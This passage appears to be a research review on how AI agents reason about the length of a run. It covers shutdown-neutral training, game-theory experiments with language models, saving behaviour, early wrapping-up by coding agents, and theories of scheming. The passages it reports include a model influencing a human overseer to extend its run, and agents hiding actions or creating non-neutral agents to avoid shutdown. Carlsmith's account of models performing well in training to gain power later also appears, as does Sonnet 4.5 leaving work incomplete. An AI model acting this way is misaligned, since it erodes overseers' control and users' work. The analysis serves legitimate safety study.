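where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier runs of the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length. Dividing by m means that a perfect short run and a perfect long run start out with equal value. The first factor lowers the reward for lengths the agent has chosen too often. If λ is 0.9 and the agent has pressed the button in seven of its first ten runs, pressing it again multiplies the reward by 0.81, while leaving it alone multiplies the reward by about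 1.23.

Since the agent cannot remember its earlier choices, it cannot deliberately alternate between lengths. The researchers prove that it does best to choose each length equally often and to collect as much as it can in whichever run it gets. Their simple agents learned to do this without many more training runs than ordinary agents needed.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks, trained on 976 grids and tested on 200 new ones. The agents scored about 0.75 out of 1 for neutrality. In a single grid, that would mean choosing one of two lengths about 79% of the time. They also scored about 0.75 for usefulness, the share of available coin value they collected given the length they chose. That was 11% or 18% higher than for conventionally trained agents, depending on the learning algorithm. Cullen and colleagues suspect that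 the randomness kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* applies the method to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before training, Qwen chose the longer run 99.5% of the time and Llama 79%. After training on 2,048 prompts, both chose it about half the time and almost never picked the worse option for a given length.

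The researchers then offered the models a choice like the one with 100 units, where choosing a longer run raised the expected score but lowered the score at every length. Training cut the average probability of choosing the longer run from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. Both models ended well below half, so training did more than make them choose at random. But neither model consistently refused the longer run, and Llama also became reluctant to prolong a run even when this would have improved its score at every length. In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model influenced a human overseer to get a longer run 91% of the time before training and 47% after. The second figure is so close to half that the model may have been choosing at random.

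### Whether a neutral agent would still accumulate

A neutral agent would still save for later spending. In the ten-step toy economy, every plan has the same length, so neutrality changes nothing. An agent with the linear rule still builds its stock to 235.8 units before spending it. If the end is uncertain, a neutral agent plans as if it could not affect the odds of each ending time, like the agents that faced a random ending. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that cares only about making paperclips would still have reason to build a factory if this produced more paperclips in runs of a given length.

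A neutral agent has no incentive to give up points for a reserve whose only purpose is to keep the run going. In the gambler's ruin example, it would exchange its units for points and accept the higher risk of ruin. In a Sugarscape world, a neutral agent that valued offspring might still forage, because it would need 150 units to reproduce. That energy would also keep it alive, so a researcher could not tell from its balance whether it was neutral.

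In the gridworld experiments by Thornley and his colleagues, agents collect coins but never spend or invest them, so the results do not show how the training affects saving. A researcher could compare a model before and after the training in two economies, one that lasts a fixed number of steps and one that ends when the agent's resources run out. If the theory is right, the training should reduce saving only in the second.

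Thorstad objects that neutral agents do badly when a longer run would achieve more. If a short run has one coin and a long run has 100, an ordinary agent takes the long run and collects all 100, while a neutral agent chooses at random and averages 50.5. Both get a perfect usefulness score because each collects every coin available in the run it chose. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* acknowledges that this score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Thornley argues that neutral agents can be useful in that sense too, but he and his colleagues have not yet tested this.

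The objection matters for any agent that has to manage money. If bankruptcy ends the run, a neutral agent has no reason to give up anything to stay solvent, which would make it a poor choice to run a company. A developer could avoid this by letting the run continue to its usual length after a bankruptcy and counting the loss against the agent.

Other objections concern whether neutrality would last. An agent without a preference between options of different lengths might swap a good long run for a short one, and then swap the short one for a long run worse than the first. It might then change its preferences to avoid such losses. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid the losses by making a plan and sticking to it.

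A neutral agent might also create agents that are not neutral. Thornley's team concedes that neutrality does not rule this out, but points out that exact copies would be neutral too, and that a neutral agent would not sacrifice anything to hide its actions to avoid an early shutdown. The second point is weaker if hiding requires no sacrifice, or if it also helps the agent get more done in a run of a given length.

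## How language models act when the horizon is stated

A language model that is told which round is last may work out how the ending affects its payoffs, or it may just recognise a familiar kind of game and play it the usual way. Textbooks explain that a selfish player defects in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, so a model could have learned that move in training without being able to derive it. In a sandbox economy with new rules, a model that relies on recall may have nothing useful to recall.

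Most of the evidence comes from games in which players decide whether to cooperate. There is less on saving.

### An announced tenth round

Affonso told 25 models how many rounds they would play and showed them every earlier move. The analysis of endings covers 7,668 ten-round sequences from the prisoner's dilemma and similar games. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in at least 99% of first rounds and 57% of last rounds. Gemini 3 Pro started at 87%, stayed above 54% through round nine and never cooperated in round ten. GPT-5 Nano, a small model, cooperated less than 2.7% of the time in every round.

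Gemini 3 Pro clearly responded to the ending. The leading models played each opponent only once per game, and some models had as few as 56 trials in cooperation games. Even so, a model that tended to cooperate in more than about 5% of last rounds would be unlikely to show no cooperation in 56 of them.

Gemini's timing also works well against opponents that retaliate. With the payoffs used earlier (3 points each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector while the other player gets 0), a player who defects only in the last of ten rounds earns 32 points against tit-for-tat. Defecting from round nine on earns 30, the same as never defecting. Affonso likens Gemini's play to the reputation-building that Kreps and colleagues described, and reports that the Gemini 3 models' explanations switched from words like "trust" to words like "defect" in the last round. This behavior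 is consistent with a deliberate plan, but it could also come from a model that had simply learned to defect at the end.

Claude Opus 4.6 is harder to interpret. Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation for its own sake, since the Claude models mention fairness in their explanations even in round ten, but accepts that they may not be inclined to reason backward from the end. The drop from 99% to 57% may be a partial response to the ending, or it may only reflect how Claude's opponents played. Claude played only against fixed computer strategies, some of which defect. It cooperated 92.8% of the time after an opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after an opponent had defected. If those rates held in round ten, and about 59% of its opponents had cooperated in round nine, it would cooperate in 57% of last rounds without responding to the ending at all. A researcher could test this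 by comparing rounds nine and ten using only the games in which the opponent had just cooperated.

GPT-5 Nano's results don't show how it treats a horizon, because an agent would defect in every round whether it used backward induction or defected out of habit without considering the ending. Distinguishing the two would require a comparison with an open-ended game.

### Ten rounds or an open end

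Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, compared fixed and random game lengths using six open models from the Qwen 2.5 family, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four copies of a model played a public goods game in which each player received 20 tokens per round and could put any number of them into a shared pot. Each token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to every player, so contributing a token left the contributor 0.6 tokens worse off but the group better off. One version lasted ten rounds. In the other, the game had an 80% chance of continuing after each round.

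The instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter model gave 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens per round when the end was open. The smaller models gave about the same whether the end was open or fixed. With an 80% chance of continuing after each round, the open-ended game lasts five rounds on average, half as long as the fixed game, so expecting a longer game does not explain why the largest model gave more. Theory predicts more cooperation when the end is open, so the result is consistent with the model either working this out or recalling it.

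Teo concludes that the models rely on recall, recognising the type of game without working out what to do in a particular round. The argument depends on the end of the fixed game, where no model size showed the last-round drop that backward induction predicts. Even when the prompt announced the final round, the largest model gave its usual amount at every randomness setting except one, and that exception did not recur. In the standard game, without the extra announcement, the 32-billion-parameter model still gave 8 tokens in round ten and the 7-billion-parameter model gave 15.6, compared with about 3 for people. The largest model did respond to other details, giving about half a token more when told that the other players would each give one token more.

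That is plausible for these models under these conditions. But the models had to answer with only a number, which left them little opportunity to reason. The sample prompt for the announced final round also describes a ten-round task and lists only two past rounds. If the models received that text, their input included good reason to doubt that the game was ending.

### A shrinking chance of another round

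In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Payne and Alloui-Cros had models play the prisoner's dilemma against each other and against ten classic strategies, with the payoffs given above. In the prompt, they told the models to maximise their total score and stated the chance that the match would end after each round. They also asked the models to explain each move before making it.

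| Chance of ending | Average length | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 10 rounds | 85.2% | 87.6% | 63.1% | 80.9% |
| 25% | 4 rounds | 76.8% | 87.1% | 47.3% | 80.2% |
| 75% | 1.3 rounds | 2.2% | 95.7% | not tested | not tested |

The percentages show how often each model cooperated. With these payoffs, a player can gain from cooperating only if another round is at least 50% likely, and Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped cooperating when the probability was below that. GPT-4o mini cooperated more in the shortest matches, where it had the least to gain from doing so.

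GPT-4o mini kept opening by cooperating in short matches, when it should have defected. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe it as becoming nicer as matches got shorter, but their figures don't establish that. When matches last 1.3 rounds on average, about three quarters of all moves are opening moves, when a player has no defection to punish yet. In ten-round matches, only about a tenth are. A player who always opened by cooperating and then punished defection would therefore seem nicer in short matches than in long ones.

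Strategies that scored well could gain copies between the five phases of a tournament, so the mix of opponents could change. With a 75% chance of ending, Gemini grew from two of the 24 agents to 16, while GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase. GPT-4o mini's 95.7% therefore comes from only 194 moves, all made before Gemini made up most of the population. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once.

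Two other language models classified a tenth of the written explanations. When the game had a 75% chance of ending, 99% of the sampled Gemini explanations referred to how long it might last, compared with three of ten from GPT-4o mini. When the chance was 25%, Gemini cooperated 62.5% of the time if it mentioned the horizon and 81.6% if it did not. The OpenAI models cooperated about as often when they mentioned it (81.8%) as when they did not (78.4%).

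Payne and Alloui-Cros infer that reasoning about the horizon drives the models' decisions. The correlation gives some support for this, but a model already inclined to defect might mention the possible ending as a justification. A model can also mention the horizon without using it well. In one explanation, GPT-4o mini noted the 75% chance that the game would end, then chose to cooperate to build trust in case it continued.

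### Skipping a payment that was needed

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five models in a game where defecting in the last round is often a mistake, even for a selfish player. Six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, they keep whatever they did not contribute. If it falls short, a disaster destroys all their savings with a probability stated in the prompt. The group reaches the target if everyone contributes 2 units in every round.

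When all six players were copies of Qwen3-235B, most paid 2 units a round and then nothing in round ten. The groups reached the target in only 2% of games, although every group would have reached it if each player had repeated its previous payment in round ten.

Qwen3-235B did the same beside five computer players who always paid 2 units. By round ten it had paid 18 units and had 22 left. Paying 2 more would have left it with a certain 20. Skipping the payment left it with 22 if no disaster followed and nothing otherwise. If the risk of disaster is q, skipping is better on average only if

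22(1 − q) > 20,

which requires q to be below about 9%. The lowest risk in these games was 10%. At a risk of 90%, skipping reduced its expected savings from 20 units to 2.2.

A player who reasoned about only the last round would still have paid. Huynh and colleagues also found that in games among its own copies, Qwen3-235B skipped the last payment as often when the group needed it as when it did not, so it seems to have responded to the round number. This is the best evidence that a model can treat the last round as special without working out why. It also means that defection in round ten of an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is correct, is weak evidence that a model worked out its move.

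Other models handled the ending better. GPT-5.6 Luna mostly skipped the last payment when the group did not need it, and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly stopped paying once the pool was full. When the group was one round of payments short, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite failed to pay in only 0.1% of cases, while Qwen3-235B failed to pay in 92%. But Gemini paid exactly 2 units in almost every round at every level of risk, so it may simply have been following a rule to pay an equal share.

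The outcome of a game can also be settled before its last round. If five of the six players have contributed nothing for six or seven rounds, the sixth cannot save the group. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 still contributed an average of 12 and 11 units, respectively, after that point. The prompt did not show the running total, so they may have miscounted. In a sandbox economy, a similar error would look like continued investment in a project that could no longer succeed.

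Some models could also work out the better plan without following it. Asked in separate conversations whether reaching the target or giving nothing would earn more, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly, and their answers changed with the risk. But the amounts they gave hardly changed between low and high risk. A player who strongly disliked risk might also behave this way, so the difference between their answers and their behavior is not necessarily an error.

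### Why the results differ

Teo suggests that larger models may be able to reason backward from a known end. Size probably matters, since only the largest model in the Qwen 2.5 family responded to the horizon. But size does not explain everything. Qwen3-235B, which is about seven times larger than Teo's biggest model, identified the last round but handled it badly. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models in Affonso's study, may not have responded to the ending at all.

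Whether a model reasons before it answers may also matter. In Kang's experiment, described earlier, a small Qwen model followed a cooperative plan reliably only when a procedure made it simulate later rounds. But reasoning at length is not enough to make a model respond to the horizon. DeepSeek R1, which is designed to reason at length, cooperated at about the same rate throughout Affonso's ten-round games. Affonso also found that turning on extended reasoning changed the overall cooperation rates of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by no more than 2 percentage points.

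Prompts can change the result by changing what the model takes its goal to be. In the collective-risk game, four of the five models kept paying even when the stated risk was zero and paying could not help anyone. After Huynh and colleagues told the models that only their own final cash mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's average total fell from 18 units to 0.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's from 19.9 to 1.4. Affonso's sample prompt lists the points for each outcome but does not tell the model to maximise them, so some last-round cooperation may reflect a guess about the purpose of the game.

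Qwen3-235B's skipped payments also depended on the prompt's wording. The original prompt hinted twice at an equal split. Without those hints, Qwen3-235B paid in almost 35 of its 40 units on average, and its groups reached the target but paid far more than necessary. Its dropout rate in round ten varied widely across prompts, so dropping out is not a fixed trait even for a single model.

Prompts and opponents together can have a very large effect on cooperation. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time in Affonso's study but 76.8% and 85.2% of the time in Payne and Alloui-Cros's two longer kinds of match. GPT-4o mini cooperated about 50% of the time in the first study and 87 to 88% in the second. The studies used different games, opponents and instructions, so these gaps can't be attributed to the random ending alone. Of these four studies, only Teo's compared a fixed number of rounds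 with an open end in the same game.

### From cooperation to saving

Nothing accumulates in a prisoner's dilemma, so the ending matters only because the other player can't reward or retaliate after it. An agent that saves resources must instead consider how many steps it has left to use them.

In the toy economy with the linear rule, a model could do very well by changing its behavior only at the last step. Under the logarithmic rule, the agent has to raise the share it spends at every step, and an agent that can buy machines has to stop buying them well before the end. A drop in cooperation at round ten is poor evidence that a model could do either.

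Continued cooperation is also poor evidence that a model would hoard. Claude Opus 4.6 may have cooperated in round ten because defecting would have hurt the other player. Spending its own savings would hurt nobody, so the same model might spend them all.

The collective-risk game is more like saving, because the pool grows from round to round and the players contribute to it from a limited stock. It resembles the bridge discussed earlier, which is useless until everybody has paid the last instalment. But whatever a player keeps counts as its payoff, so the game cannot test whether a model would use up its own resources before the end.

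### Financial advice for a whole life

Human savers have a horizon too, though an uncertain one. In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues examined what would happen if people followed a language model's advice on spending and investing every year. They asked 1,000 American adults to write prompts describing their finances and asking for advice. They then simulated people from age 22 to 89, with retirement at 65 and realistic risks to their jobs, investments and lives.

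Each year, the simulation assigned each person a prompt written by somebody of similar age, income and employment status, and updated details such as age and income to match the person. GPT-5.2 gave written advice, and a second model converted it into dollar amounts. GPT-5.2 had no memory of earlier years, so it could not follow a plan of its own from one year to the next.

The advice favoured saving at every stage. Nearly everybody who followed it had more than $10,000 by age 30, and typical wealth at retirement exceeded $1 million. To measure how patient the advice was, Choukhmane and colleagues estimated the annual discount factor that would make a standard model of lifetime saving produce similar wealth during working life. It was 1.034. A factor above 1 gives next year's spending more weight than this year's, whereas a perfectly patient person would weight them equally. The factors for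 Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra were 1.054 and 1.032.

In retirement, more than 98% of the recommended withdrawals were 4% or less of the person's assets, which matches a popular rule of thumb. A retiree who withdrew 4% of the remaining money each year from 65 to 89 would still have 36% of the original sum left, even if the money earned nothing. In the standard model, which allows for uncertainty about how long people live, almost nobody withdrew so little.

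The advice also made little use of savings in an emergency. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by roughly half, and the advice cut their spending by a similar percentage even if they had large savings. In the standard model, people drew on their savings and their consumption barely fell. The recommended amounts clustered at round numbers, with 31% of saving rates at multiples of 10%. This suggests that GPT-5.2 relied more on familiar rules than on calculating how long the money had to last.

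Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that the model may recommend high saving because people tend to save less than they are told to. A wish to leave an inheritance would also justify slow spending, but few prompts mentioned one.

The researchers tried a structured prompt that listed the person's full financial situation, stated assumptions about taxes and returns, and asked for advice based on life-cycle planning. With this prompt, the withdrawals clustered less at or below 4%, and the implied discount factor fell to 0.99. So the model can take more account of a person's stage of life when the prompt encourages it. But the prompt changed several things at once, so we can't attribute its effect to the horizon alone.

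The study measures the advice models give people, and a model might manage its own resources differently. The result still matters for predicting how models behave in a sandbox economy, because a model that falls back on rules for household finance would save too much in a short episode. A large final balance would then come from applying rules that are sound for households where they don't fit, and would not be evidence that the model was seeking resources for itself.

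### Models that save for themselves

Choukhmane and colleagues mention two 2025 studies that used language-model agents as savers. In Hao and Xie's study, agents decided how much to consume and save over two periods. Verstyuk and Douglas used a well-known model economy in which many households save to protect themselves against changes in income. Households in the standard version of that economy live forever, so they have no last period to plan for.

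A two-period problem has a known end and is a good first test of whether a model keeps anything for later. But it involves only one real decision, because the second period is the last. Under the logarithmic rule without discounting, the best choice is to spend half the stock in the first period, which is also what a model that defaults to even splits would do.

CEO-Bench tests agents over more than one step, and its 50-day version shortened the horizon, but the results do not show whether the agents then invested a smaller share of their money. Large commercial models did respect a stated deadline when they chose between an early and a late payment, but that test involved only one decision.

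A more revealing experiment would give one model a private stock, explain the logarithmic rule and vary the number of steps. The model should spend 50% of the stock at the first step if there are two steps, 14% if there are seven and 8% if there are thirteen. A model that follows a household savings rule would probably spend about the same share at the first step however many steps there are. A model that has learned only that the last step is special would spend everything left at that step but might not raise its spending gradually beforehand.

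The researcher could also change the horizon during the run. At step 5 of 10, the agent should spend a sixth of its stock. If the researcher then announces that the run will last 20 steps, it should spend only a sixteenth. A model that consistently adjusts this way when the numbers are changed is probably working out how long its resources have to last.

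## What language models assume when no end is stated

A model that isn't told how long a run will last may guess from the situation, follow a habit from training, or not consider the ending at all. Researchers have to infer which from its behavior, and the evidence so far is mixed. Some coding agents have hurried to finish as if they were nearly out of time, while agents in a simulated town held on to money as if they had years to spend it.

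### Four kinds of ending

A language-model agent could have at least four endings in mind. Imagine a model that runs a shop in a simulated economy.

For a language model running a shop, the nearest ending is often the limit of its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). Once the record of the run fills the window, the model can no longer see everything that has happened, but the shop still has its cash and goods. An agent that expected everything to stop at that point would have no reason to reorder, while one that expected to continue with a shortened record would have good reason to reorder and to write notes for itself.

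The task ends when the agent has done what the user asked for, such as running the shop for a month. Any money left is then useful only if it counts towards the score or helps with another task. But the deployment, the whole period in which an operator keeps the agent running, may cover hundreds of tasks. Cash, tools or passwords from one task can be useful in the next, so an agent that plans for the deployment has a reason to accumulate them even when its present task is nearly done.

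Eventually the developer retires the model. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by October 2026 its guide *Prompting best practices* marked the model as deprecated. Saving resources for use after retirement makes sense only for an agent that cares what happens once its service ends, much as a person may save for heirs.

These endings can lead to opposite decisions. The earlier machine costs 10 units and yields 2 in every later step. Suppose the context window has room for four more steps but the task has twenty left. An agent that expects everything to end with the window would expect to lose units by buying the machine, while one that expects the task to continue would expect to gain them.

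Software can make a full context window fairly harmless. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system that keeps the complete record of a session outside the window, so the model can look up earlier events. If the program that calls the model crashes, another resumes from the last recorded event. But the model may lack this information or fail to act on it.

### Coding agents that finish early

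*Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes how the model behaved in Devin, Cognition's coding agent. Sonnet 4.5 was the first model Cognition had seen that was aware of its own context window. Near the limit, it summarised its progress and settled more quickly on fixes that would complete the task. It also took shortcuts or left work incomplete when it believed the window was nearly full, even if it had plenty of room. Its estimates of the remaining tokens were very precise but consistently too low. Cognition called this behaviour "context anxiety", though the term isn't evidence that the model feels anything.

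Instructions to keep going worked only when Cognition repeated them at both the beginning and the end of the prompt. Another remedy, which worked better than expected, was to enable a version with a one-million-token window but cap its use at 200,000 tokens. The model then behaved normally. In effect, this raised the limit the model assumed without letting it use the extra room, so that assumption is a likely cause of the shortcuts. The evidence is informal, since Cognition gives no failure rates or number of runs, and the long-window version may have differed in other ways.

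While the model cut its current work short, it put more effort into notes for later. It wrote summaries to files unprompted, especially near the end of the window, and sometimes used more tokens on them than on the problem itself. Such notes can outlast the window. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, which accompanied the launch of Sonnet 4.5, introduced a memory tool that lets the model keep files from one conversation to the next. An observer who looked only at the notes would conclude that the model expected to continue, and one who looked only at the unfinished work would conclude that it did not. (Cognition found the notes less useful than its own memory system, because they sometimes left out important details of the task.)

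Sonnet 4.5 also ran many commands at once early in the window and became more cautious near the limit. An agent has reason to keep some tokens in reserve, even though unused tokens are worth nothing once the window closes, because running out halfway through an edit could ruin the work.

### Whether later models still do it

Anthropic's engineers ran into the same problem with agents that build software over several hours, and their post about this work compares two remedies. Compaction summarises the earlier part of the conversation so that the same agent can continue with a shorter record. A context reset clears the window and starts a new agent with a written handover. Compaction was not enough for Sonnet 4.5, so the engineers added resets, which made each run slower and more expensive.

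They dropped the resets for the next model they tried, Claude Opus 4.5, and relied on compaction in a single continuous session. The post says the early finishing largely stopped, while *Scaling Managed Agents* says it stopped entirely. Neither gives figures, so it is hard to tell how much of it remained.

Some 2026 models still occasionally wrap up work early. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that in very long sessions the model can suggest starting a new one, offer to summarise and hand over, or trim its own work. This happens most often when the software shows the model a countdown of remaining tokens. Anthropic advises developers to hide the countdown where possible, or to tell the model that it has ample room. The company's general guide still recommends, as its Claude 4 guide did, telling models about automatic compaction, because they may otherwise start wrapping up near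 the token limit.

Early stopping can have other causes. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes announces its next step without taking it, or asks permission for something the user has already requested. Anthropic's suggested remedy includes an instruction not to stop because the session is long, but much of the effect comes from the opening, where the model is told that it is working autonomously and that nobody is watching in real time. Many of these stops therefore probably happen because the model expects the user to reply, and a model waiting for a reply may expect a long future.

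A researcher studying a sandbox economy could easily mistake the effect of a filling context window for an effect of the economy. Suppose a model has a window of 200,000 tokens and each step of the economy adds 2,000. The window fills after about 100 steps, even if the economy runs for 365. Investment might fall around step 100 and recover once a summary frees up space, though the economy hasn't changed. The researcher can check by halving the amount of text per step. If the drop moves to about step 200, the window is the likely cause.

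### A windfall that agents did not spend

The results from the simulated Nepalese town seem to suggest that the agents assumed a long horizon. The 20 agents who each received 5,000 rupees still held nearly all of it about 13 simulated days later. Regmi and colleagues found that these agents spent an average of 2,096 rupees on purchases in that time, while the 80 agents in the same runs who received nothing spent 1,896. The 200-rupee difference is 4% of the windfall and is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

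If an agent planned to spread its money evenly, with no growth or discounting, spending 4% in 13 days would imply that it meant the money to last about eleven months. The researchers' other estimate, 3.3%, would imply about thirteen months. But the true figure could be zero, so the agents may equally have had no plan for the money.

The contrast with people may be smaller than it looks. The human range of 20 to 50% comes partly from a study by David Johnson, Jonathan Parker and Nicholas Souleles, which measured what American households spent during the three months in which they received a tax rebate. Regmi and colleagues tracked the agents' windfall for less than three months, but if the agents had kept up their pace for that long, they would have spent 23 to 28% of it.

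The agents also had little reason to spend more. The paper names two ways an ordinary resident could use money, buying food and paying other agents. It does not report what food did for the agents that bought it, or what the researchers told the agents about the length of the run. If food had no effect, buying more would have been pointless under any horizon. Money was not scarce either. In the ordinary runs, median wealth at the end was about 24,300 rupees, enough for more than five months at the rate the agents without a windfall were spending. Another 5,000 rupees might not change the plans of an agent with that much in reserve. Poorer recipients would be more informative, and anyone could study them separately because the researchers have released every transaction.

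The agents were busy with other things, so general inactivity doesn't explain the result. They kept inviting one another to talk, although 97% of the invitations failed, mostly because somebody was already in too many conversations. They received the same error message thousands of times without measurably shifting towards other actions. Agents that repeat a failing action this often may also buy their usual meals without considering their bank balance.

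Part of the inaction may have a technical cause. In the two-week runs with Qwen3.8-27B, the model used in the windfall experiment, 15.2% of calls stopped because the reply reached its length limit. Regmi and colleagues do not report how many of those replies would have led to a purchase. Cut-off replies would affect both groups, so they cannot explain the similarity, but they could make all the agents look thriftier than they were.

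Two further experiments are relevant to whether the agents had a savings plan. Removing their memory tools lowered median wealth by 4.1%, which could easily be due to chance. We would expect this if the agents were following a routine, but the comparison used six matched pairs of runs, and none included a windfall. Replacing Qwen with a different model, gpt-oss-20b, lowered median wealth by 22.9%. That model also failed at economic actions more than twice as often as Qwen, so its agents may have been poorer because they made mistakes rather than because they were more willing to spend.

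Routine seems a better explanation than prudence, but a model playing its role well could also have kept the money, because a resident of a real town expects to live for decades and wouldn't plan around the end of a simulation. A researcher could distinguish the explanations by giving agents a windfall and later cutting their wages. A prudent agent should draw on the money to keep up its spending, while an agent following a routine would have no particular reason to hold its spending steady.

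### Cooperation up to a hidden last round

Cooperation can also be evidence that a model expects more rounds, because cooperating usually benefits a player only if another round is likely. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, had seven models play 400 games of the prisoner's dilemma against one another and against copies of themselves. The payoffs were the same as in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournament, but the players could also exchange messages. Every game lasted 15 rounds. The prompt showed the current round number but gave no information about when the game would end.

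The first version of the paper, from March 2026, described the games' length as random with a known maximum, and compared the models' play with the constant defection that backward induction predicts. Cooperation appeared to fall to 76% as the games went on. The two authors later checked the raw transcripts and corrected both points. The players had received no information about the length, so the backward-induction benchmark did not apply.

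Most of the fall in cooperation came from the software, which limited each reply to 1,024 tokens. Models that reasoned at length sometimes reached the limit before answering, and the software recorded the empty reply as a defection. This happened in 1,498 of the 1,920 moves by one model, Kimi K2. Without the empty replies, cooperation was 94.5% in the first two rounds, 89.4% in rounds nine and ten, and 89.5% in the last five.

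Even the corrected figures may understate cooperation, because the other player saw the false defections and may have retaliated. The correction does not remove those responses. Retaliation could explain some of the decline after the opening rounds.

The models gave no sign of expecting the game to stop at round ten, a common length in such experiments. But the results are weak evidence of how far ahead they looked. With these payoffs, cooperation can be worthwhile whenever the chance of another round is at least 50%, so a player that expected only one more round on average could still cooperate. Some models may not have considered the future at all. GPT-4o mini, one of the seven, also cooperated in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournament when it knew that the game had a 75% chance of ending after each round. To learn whether hiding the ending mattered, researchers would need to repeat the games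 and tell the models in advance that round fifteen is the last.

The recording error could also affect sandbox economies. If software treats an empty reply as a decision to buy nothing, a model that repeatedly reaches its output limit before answering will appear to be saving. Researchers should record missing replies separately and check whether the conclusions change without them.

### Goals that extend beyond training

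Training could lead a model to assume a short horizon or a long one. Rewards stop at the end of a training episode, but a goal the model has learned may still apply afterwards.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines whether models might behave well during training in order to gain power later. He distinguishes the episode that looks natural to a researcher, such as one conversation, from the "incentivized episode", which is the period over which training pressures the model to care about the consequences of its actions. A model has a beyond-episode goal if it cares about what happens after that period.

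Whether training would discourage such a goal depends on the training task. Suppose two agents train in the ten-step toy economy with the linear rule. One wants to spend as many units as possible by step 10. The other wants to spend as many as possible eventually, and assumes that the economy will continue. The first agent spends 235.8 units at step 10. The second is still saving then, so it earns no reward, and training would soon change its goal or its assumption. If the agents had instead trained on maths questions, where no action could bring a later benefit, both goals would have led to the same answers and rewards, so training would not have favoured either goal.

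One argument for expecting goals that extend beyond the episode is that goals have no end date unless something in training adds one. A model that learns to want a profitable shop may want it to be profitable next year too. Carlsmith also considers a less direct route. A model with a long-term goal might understand how training works and perform well so that developers will keep it and later give it more influence. Training would then reinforce the long-term goal, because it led to high rewards.

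Training can also discourage goals that extend beyond the episode. It penalises a model that gives up reward now for a gain after the episode, and planning further ahead takes extra reasoning that earns no reward. Developers can also offer a model such trades and train it to refuse them. Carlsmith thinks this might work early in training but could fail once a model can recognise the test, because it could then refuse the trade to protect its goal. He put the probability of scheming, which requires a beyond-episode goal and several other conditions, at about 25% for advanced models trained with standard methods.

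How a model accumulates resources depends heavily on its training tasks. A model trained by running shops for 30 days would have lost reward whenever it over-invested in the last week. One trained mainly on short, self-contained tasks would rarely have had to decide whether to keep investing, so its behaviour in a sandbox economy is harder to predict.

### Agents trained to be short-sighted

David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike tested whether training for short-sightedness works as intended in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They trained simple agents to maximise only their immediate reward, in a game where each choice also affected the next reward. The game resembles a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its later self, because cooperating lowers its present reward but raises its next one by more.

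To use made-up numbers, suppose that cooperating subtracts 1 point now and adds 3 at the next step. A short-sighted agent should never cooperate. But in the long run, an agent that always cooperates averages 2 points a step, compared with zero for one that never does.

Krueger and colleagues found that a second layer of training could undo the short-sightedness of agents that the first layer rewarded only for the present step. The second layer compared several agents at intervals and copied the more successful ones. Cooperating agents earned more total reward over many steps, so the second layer tended to copy them.

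Q-learning, a common method in which an agent estimates the value of each action, sometimes produced cooperation without a second layer. One likely reason is that an agent that usually cooperates keeps receiving the benefits of its earlier cooperation and can wrongly credit them to its current choice. The researchers solved both problems by moving the agents between copies of the environment, so that each agent inherited the results of another agent's choices.

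With the second layer, later rewards influenced training, so by Carlsmith's definition the agents' incentivized episode was longer than the reward rule implied, and they had not acquired beyond-episode goals. Something similar could happen with language models if a developer compares several versions over weeks of use and builds on the best one. The experiment shows that this kind of selection can lengthen an agent's horizon, but the agents were too simple for us to infer much about how often this would happen in a language model.

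Training could also have produced the opposite assumption in Sonnet 4.5. Cognition suspects the model learned during training to anticipate how many tokens its commands would produce. If training runs stopped when the context window was full and unfinished work received no reward, training would have favoured agents that hurried near the limit. This explanation is a guess, since neither Cognition nor Anthropic gives a cause in its account of the behaviour.

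### How to measure an assumed horizon

The simplest way to find out how long a model expects a run to last is to ask it. A researcher can copy the run partway through and ask the copy, so that the question doesn't influence the original. Asking for several probabilities reveals more than asking for a single number. An answer of "20 more steps" could come from a model that expects a fixed end at that point, or from one that assigns a 50% chance to at least 20 more steps and a 10% chance to at least 200. The researcher should also ask separately how long the model expects the context window, the task and the deployment to last.

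A model may give a sensible answer and then not act on it, so its answers need checking against its behaviour. In the collective-risk game described earlier, several models could work out the better plan when asked but did not change their payments to match.

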